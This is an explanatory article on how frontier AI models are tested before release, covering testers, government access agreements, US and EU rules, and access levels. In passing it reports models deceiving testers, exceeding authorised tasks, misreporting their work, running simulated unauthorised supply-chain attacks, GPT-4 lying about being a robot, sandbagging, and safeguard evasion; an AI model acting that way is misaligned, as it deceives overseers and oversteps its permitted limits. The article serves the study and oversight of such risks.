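# Evaluating AI models before they are released

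## What it means to test a model the public has not seen

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before the model is released. Developers run most of these tests themselves. Government institutes, non-profit groups and hired firms run others by agreement with the developer. The models tested are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time.

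No fixed score makes a model a frontier model, so testers have to decide which models deserve attention before they know how capable those models are. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, picks systems that look likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It can take the computing power used in training as a rough guide, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, though its staff admit that this could miss other risky systems. Companies use the word "frontier" more freely. On OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the phrase "new frontier model" is partly a description and partly advertising.

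Testers work on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Training adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, so two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently. Strictly speaking, a result holds only for the checkpoint tested.

Safeguards keep a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model, including filters (often separate programs called classifiers) that screen requests and answers, and monitoring of how people use the system. A developer can run the same checkpoint with all of these safeguards on or with some of them off. Testers often want a version with reduced safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the harmful thing.

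### Four kinds of unreleased model

The simplest kind of unreleased model is one awaiting launch. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, and the public got the model on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the tests the organisation ran in between.

Other models are used inside the company that built them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work alone on a problem for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use, noticed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed, and paused access. It then used those failures to develop new tests and monitoring, and restored limited use.

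A developer can also restrict a model to selected partners. GPT-6 Astra began that way in September 2026. A limited set of organisations had access immediately, while paying ChatGPT users had to wait some days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in those tests and went beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, nearly two months later according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

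A model can move between these conditions quickly. GPT-6 Astra was still "upcoming" in August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. A month later, it had reached its first outside customers.

The term "pre-deployment testing" is somewhat inaccurate, because the tests come before public release but may not finish before the developer starts using the model for its own work. That use is also deployment in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI speaks of deploying models internally, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to report its tests and safety measures, has a separate part on internal deployment.

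Public release may not always be the moment that matters most. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, drawn from more than two dozen sources, that the two companies are struggling to control internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. This is a second-hand account of what insiders told a reporter, so it deserves some caution. But Anthropic itself, through a spokesperson, also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

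### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Pre-release tests measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and each needs a different kind of test.

To test a model's hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute makes extensive use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system, give the model software tools, and leave it to find a way in. A program can score these tasks by checking whether the model produced the flag. Tests in chemistry and biology seldom have such a clear result, so testers ask the model questions or run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closer to the real worry, but they are slow, and the institute does not consider them practical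 for every subject. All ability scores depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training, so a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

Tendency means what the model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a honeypot, a tempting shortcut that the model should not take. The testers give the model a hacking problem that is very hard or impossible and watch whether it goes outside its assigned scope. OpenAI's own figures are 48.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, on the company blog noze, repeats these figures.

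On those numbers the newer model looks far better behaved. Yet UK AISI, the British institute, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through the software it relies on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that these attacks were simulated and touched no real systems. The two findings need not contradict each other, because the staged situations differ. They do suggest that one test cannot measure how well a model stays within its limits in general. A score for tendency describes a model's conduct in a particular situation, and how far it carries over to others is an open question.

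To test the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio asked for help evading biosecurity screening under several safeguard settings on the same checkpoint. With the outer classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused, although earlier Astra models had refused in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the inner safeguards.

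The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows why the distinction matters. According to Mint, the problem went beyond its greater power, because the model sometimes continued without asking permission and misreported what it had done. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", giving up when a task gets difficult, and the company described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. If that is right, making a model more useful can make its tendencies worse, and a developer who tested only for ability would see an improvement.

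### The testers

Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still happens inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and similar companies. In-house teams can test a model throughout training and change it when they find a weakness. But they also work for the company that wants to sell it. The main case for third-party evaluators, who work outside that company, is that someone with no stake in selling the model should check the company's claims.

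Two government bodies matter most, and both have changed their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The American body, a unit of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted by MeriTalk. Since October 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI is still the convenient name because most of the record dates from the years when the body was called that.

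The latest change seems to be mostly a change of name. The duties listed in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, closely follow the 2025 list, with "SI systems" replacing "AI systems". The centre is still meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its place in government may be less settled. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of 12 October 2026 that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

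Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of threats that private groups lack. Among independent research groups, the non-profit METR studies how well models carry out long tasks without supervision, and Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden aims. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo.

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, is one of the contractors that run private evaluations for AI developers, and it also publishes its own. In its announcement of a public hazard tracker, Gray Swan (2026) stressed that, unlike in its private work, it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. The company is promoting its tracker, but the contrast also suggests that paying clients may have some editorial control over private evaluations. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*,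 notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions persist about the field's independence and its science.

The last group, which overlaps with the contractors, is the owners of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks testers use to compare models. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered a question even when they identified that it might serve a harmful purpose. Scale keeps the questions out of circulation because a model trained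 on them can score well without having the skill being tested.

### Why test early, and why it is harder

The most obvious reason to test a model before release is that the developer can still fix the problems testers find. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated configurations on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before launch. The fix took OpenAI little effort, and the public never had access to the weak variant.

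The argument for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, train away the refusals and run the result on a private machine, and the developer cannot recall the copies. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. An assessment of public weights can warn people and may improve the next version, but it cannot change the files users already have. Companies that keep their weights on their own servers can tighten a filter or withdraw a model at any time. For them, early testing is meant to prevent the harm users could do before anyone noticed the fault.

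Early tests are still not sufficient. OpenAI concluded from its experience with its long-running model that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited, closely monitored use has to follow. This conclusion suits a company that wants to put models into use, but the failures OpenAI describes are real evidence for it. Testing is also risky in itself, because it requires running the model. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of internal development and testing grow with capability.

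An unreleased model is harder to test than a public one mainly because outsiders cannot repeat the work. A sceptic who doubts a surprising score for a public model can run the same questions that afternoon, but has no access to an unreleased model, and the exact checkpoint may never become available to anyone else. Readers then have to judge the method from whatever the testers and the developer choose to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues for fuller reporting for this reason, and adds that testing before deployment sometimes happens under severe time pressure. UK AISI tries to cope by designing its tests, and even drafting the form of its report, before the model arrives.

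### From GPT-4 to the agreements of 2026

The best-known early case is GPT-4. Before launching it in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. In one exercise, where a researcher carried out the model's actions, the model asked a hired online worker to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. However, OpenAI's GPT-4 system card reports that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. This finding was preliminary because the team did not have a version with extra training for the task and did not test the final model.

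That test depended on a private arrangement between a company and a non-profit. Governments became involved at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) states that 11 countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. The responsible UK department had one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested its first frontier model before deployment.

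The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models. The EA Crux Project, a wiki, dates the agreements to 29 August 2024 and the first joint US-UK evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to November of that year. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports "more than 40" completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

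## The agreements and rules that open a model to testers

Outsiders usually get to test an unreleased model because its developer lets them. Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law that requires companies to hand over a model before launch. The UK AI Security Institute has access through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and CAISI's agreements are also voluntary. Private evaluators' access depends entirely on their contracts. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of outside firms, but the companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

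The choice isn't entirely free, because a government also buys AI systems and controls exports, which gives a company reasons to stay on good terms with it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. Anthropic nevertheless renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

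### What CAISI's agreements contain

CAISI has agreements with five developers. The original agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the American institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

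NIST described the 2026 agreements in general terms. CAISI evaluates models before release, may assess them again afterwards, and does "targeted research" with the companies. The two sides share information, and the agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to fix any fault CAISI finds. NIST announced no minimum testing period, no duty to submit every new model, and no power to delay a launch. It said that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards.

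The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters because some of the knowledge a tester needs is secret. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon has to compare its answers with correct ones, and can't keep those on a company's ordinary servers.

CAISI doesn't have all of this knowledge in-house, so it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several government agencies. The taskforce regularly gives CAISI feedback, and when a developer signs an agreement with CAISI, evaluators from other agencies may also take part in testing its models.

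Meta was not among the five companies, so Tom's Hardware seems to have overstated participation when it concluded in May that every major American frontier lab now took part. The centre also had no permanent legal standing. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to change that, but none had passed, so the executive branch could reorganise the centre or change its task without asking Congress.

While the White House was still completing an executive order on AI, officials there told CAISI to take down the announcement of the May agreements, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In June, after President Trump had signed the order, they also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Removing an announcement doesn't cancel the agreements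 behind it, and CAISI went on testing models internally. But the officials gave these instructions while they were setting up a different process in which CAISI had a smaller role.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 4 May 2026, the day before CAISI's announcement, news reports suggested that the administration was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release. Tom's Hardware gives the reason as Anthropic's Mythos, a line of models with strong hacking abilities. In April, Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. President Trump's order, signed on 2 June, was milder. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers access to unreleased models.

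Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. It lists the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, only among those the three must consult. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials complained that the order set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

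The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the benchmark measures only hacking, the order would not cover a model that gave excellent advice on making a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers. The government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to examine such a model.

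The director of the NSA then makes the decision, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. It is slightly unclear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or judging a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both and objects that one official will set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside who has the expertise to catch errors. The paper recommends independent assessors. The administration could reply that the NSA knows better than anyone what a dangerous hacking tool looks like, and that publishing the threshold would help developers aim just below it. Those are fair reasons for keeping the test secret, but they don't explain why the same person should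 do both jobs.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the model goes to "other trusted partners". Several news reports have inaccurately described this as 30 days before release. If a company planned to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government's access would start on 30 January at the earliest and end on 1 March, a month before the public launch. The order sets no minimum period, so a company that offered two days would still comply.

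The 30-day access applies to covered models, but someone has to measure a model before anyone can know that it is covered. The order allows developers to "engage" the government about models still under development, so presumably some testing, or at least some sharing of results, happens before the 30 days begin. The order leaves the details to the framework that the agencies had to write.

Most of the conditions attached to the access protect the developer. They cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use, nondisclosure and insider risk, which is the danger that someone with legitimate access copies or leaks the model. The conditions on use presumably limit what officials may do with the model besides testing it. The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems holding sensitive details about many advanced models would become an attractive target, a risk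 that such conditions can reduce but not remove. Companies that take part may also face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

The government and the developer also choose the trusted partners together. These organisations, chiefly operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early to improve their security. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Federation of American Scientists complains that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This part of the order gives officials some influence over who gets a powerful model first, though it isn't about testing.

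Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service therefore concludes that the system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The ban on licensing applies only to section 3. On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different power and issued an export control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

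Fable 5 was already on sale, and Anthropic had tested it before release with the US government and UK AISI. The company said work on its safeguards had taken thousands of hours, Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. According to Anthropic, the government acted because it believed someone had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and complained that it had received few details. Cooperation with the testers had not protected the company from a later order. A developer might conclude that it should cooperate more closely, or that cooperation has little benefit. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how such measures affect companies' willingness to comply.

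### The framework that nobody published

The agencies had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working procedure. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but wouldn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House arranged to brief the industry the next day. The timing was awkward because AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks before (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

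The developers seem to have known only part of the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that relays reporting by Axios. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these three companies and Meta had still not seen the details on the day of the briefing. Both reports can be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final version.

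The White House intended to be especially secretive about the criteria for deciding which models are covered and the method for measuring their hacking abilities, sharing them only with developers and researchers who need them. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish unclassified material. Semafor reported that the framework was likely to resemble the evaluations already under way, which would make it a smaller change than one might expect from the secrecy. But a company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join without being able to read the framework. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

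It's also unclear how the NSA and CAISI divide the work. CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, has a role in the framework, CNA reported in October, citing The Information. According to the same article, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help manage the centre. One was the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office also has a part in the new process. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre still had no permanent head. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

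More rules may follow. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. Clayton's priority so far is making companies report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The government would learn from these reports what had gone wrong with a model, including during internal tests, but its testers would not gain access to the next model.

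### Who tests first

Until September 2026, the American and British institutes had both tested Anthropic's important models before release. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, after testing by American bodies but not by UK AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

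Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, confirming that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. On Mythos 5.1, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". That makes it less likely that Anthropic was avoiding the British institute in particular. De Zoete didn't say in the letter why the company kept the model inside the United States, and Bloomberg reported that the institute never received an explanation. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

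A different explanation began to look plausible later that month, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and ITPro understood the request to apply to these models. If so, UK AISI could easily get a model only after its public release, because it would have to wait for the Americans to finish testing. No source connects the request directly with Mythos 5.1.

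A senior American official defended the request to Politico by saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI having tested Fable 5 before its release in June and GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. The policy may always have been that American testers go first, and until then they may have been quick enough for the British to test before release too. Or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

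There is a case for the American position, because a model that can break into computers is a security risk and each additional organisation that receives it is another place from which it could leak. A government might reasonably want to know how dangerous the model is before even a friendly foreign agency gets access. However, two institutes with different tests find different faults. For example, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more prone to unauthorised supply-chain attacks than an older model, although the results of OpenAI's own honeypot test had suggested the opposite. The British institute also has an annual budget about eight times the $10 million that CAISSI receives, according to the Associated Press, though the NSA's resources would also count on the American side.

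The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the report. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to it. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which leaves some doubt about whether it was also evaluating models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the request had concerned.

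Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. When a journalist asked whether the arrangement would last, he answered that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was right to be cautious, because Britain had lost early access through an informal request and regained it through informal conversations, and nothing in the public record would prevent it from losing access again.

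### Europe's code and the American states

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, including a duty to evaluate those models and test them against deliberate attacks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

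Under that chapter, a company must complete a full assessment of a model's "systemic risks" before putting the model on the European market. These are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks or a loss of human control over the model. Besides running its own tests, the company must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, good information security and a commitment to protect commercial secrets. Neither CAISI's agreements nor Executive Order 14409 contains a comparable duty.

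The code excuses a company from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. This is sensible for small updates, but the company makes the initial comparison itself, and a model can be more dangerous in a way that the comparison doesn't measure. The second is when the company has looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, so companies may need to use this exception.

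Even when neither exception applies, the developer chooses the evaluator. The code doesn't entitle any particular institute to access, so UK AISI or METR can't use it to demand a model. The European Commission comes closest to having a right of access. Under the AI Act, its AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may fine a company that refuses access. It can evaluate a model when the company's documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. However, the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the European market, so this power is better suited to checking a released model than to delaying an unreleased one.

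The American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved, though the act doesn't require the developer to use any. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so testers can have it before the report is due.

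The California law also covers some models that never go on sale. Large developers have to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state receives the company's own assessment but doesn't get to test the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is now similar to California's law, although it gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. A New York developer must still publish an account of its own risk assessment before or at release, but it can choose whether to have an outsider check that account.

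## What testers are given, and for how long

Developers who let outsiders test an unreleased model usually keep the weights on their own servers. Testers send prompts to a checkpoint through an interface and read its answers. Even this is much better than waiting for the commercial product, whose request limits can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which surveys the access that testers get or could get.

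### What each item is for

Testers need a version of the model with reduced safeguards to measure what it can do when it doesn't refuse. If they can also switch individual filters on and off, they can learn which safeguard stops a request, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model fails a hard chemistry question, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can't tell which from the answer alone, but the written reasoning can help if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

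Testers can measure rare answers better if they can see a model's probabilities as well as its text. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Testers normally see only the tokens that come out. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 2,000 attempts, a tester who samples 200 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the developer also reveals log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, the tester can add them up over the whole answer to calculate how likely the model is to produce it. This method covers only the wordings the tester thinks of. Log-probabilities can also make general estimates of a model's abilities more precise for the same number of attempts.

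Someone with bad intentions might also train the model further. To find out what it could do then, testers have to fine-tune it, or give it extra training on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that prompts don't, and testing for them this way matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves.

Testers need documents from the developer to answer other questions, such as which dangerous subjects the developer left out of the training data and whether the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, tells it to avoid a topic. The developer's own test results would show testers where their findings differ from the company's. Developers sometimes disclose very little of this. Charnock and colleagues note that in one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is useful, but it doesn't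 reveal how well OpenAI had tested.

With enough documents, outsiders can check a developer's argument as well as its model, and can find problems that prompting the model would not reveal. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal material, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. In 2026 it shared an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026). In May, METR (2026) published another review, this time of Anthropic's report on the risks from automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

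Conversations with staff are useful because testers don't always know which document to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "tell you what you're missing".

Testers also need computing credit, because long tasks are expensive to run. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. With less credit, a non-profit could afford fewer attempts at each task, which would make it harder to tell whether a failure was bad luck.

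### From black box to white box

Researchers classify access to a model by how much testers can see inside it. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data.

White-box access also gives testers the model's activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt, and testers can search them for signs of lying even when the answer looks innocent. Gradients show how small changes would affect the output, which helps testers find inputs that break the safeguards. Testers can also train the model towards a goal they choose. On models with public weights, such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that testers using only prompts missed.

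Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access with information and time to form three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, reduced-safeguard versions and written reasoning | Outline of training data, system prompt, assurances about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
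| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds tool configurations and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training goals and full access to classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, when the release depends on the result |

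The levels are meant to fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. The code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, and the paper matches AL1, AL2 and AL3 to these phrases. This is the paper's interpretation of the code, and it acknowledges that others may disagree. The paper is also not quite consistent about time, because it describes AL1 as leaving testers too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, although AL1 includes the same 20-day minimum as AL2.

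When the paper appeared in January 2026, most outside testing seems to have been around AL1 or below. Testers typically had black-box access, little information they could verify, and days rather than weeks. OpenAI had gone further in earlier years by allowing fine-tuning and showing log-probabilities, which belongs to AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details of the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. But the paper found no case of outsiders testing a closed model with white-box access. An independent researcher could therefore examine GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, more deeply than governments could examine the closed models they were testing by special agreement.

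Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgment in *Frontier AI Auditing*, using a different method. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" apply to audits of a whole company, and the higher the level, the less an auditor has to rely on the company's own claims. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Developers who share private information usually do so under individual contracts that the public can't read, and they have substantial influence over the audit's timing, scope and publication. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits, but that doesn't make the description of current practice wrong.

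### How much time testers get

The EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, while Executive Order 14409 sets a maximum of 30 days.

In a 2024 testing plan, the UK AI Security Institute expected to finish its quick automated tests in a few days, or in one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Worrying results would lead to another one or two weeks of tests with more manual work. A large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of attacks by experts and possibly uplift studies. If these stages run one after another, a model that causes serious concern takes well over a month to test. A tester with one week may not get past the automated stage, which the institute associated with low accuracy and low confidence that it had seen the model's best performance.

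Testing time became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. METR said it had less time to test them than it had for an earlier model, o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, so its results were closer to a lower bound than to a measurement of what the models could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. It told the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Early checkpoints give testers more time, but the model may still change before release.

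Anthropic's testers were in a similar position that year. According to Charnock and colleagues, they had a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and at most a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

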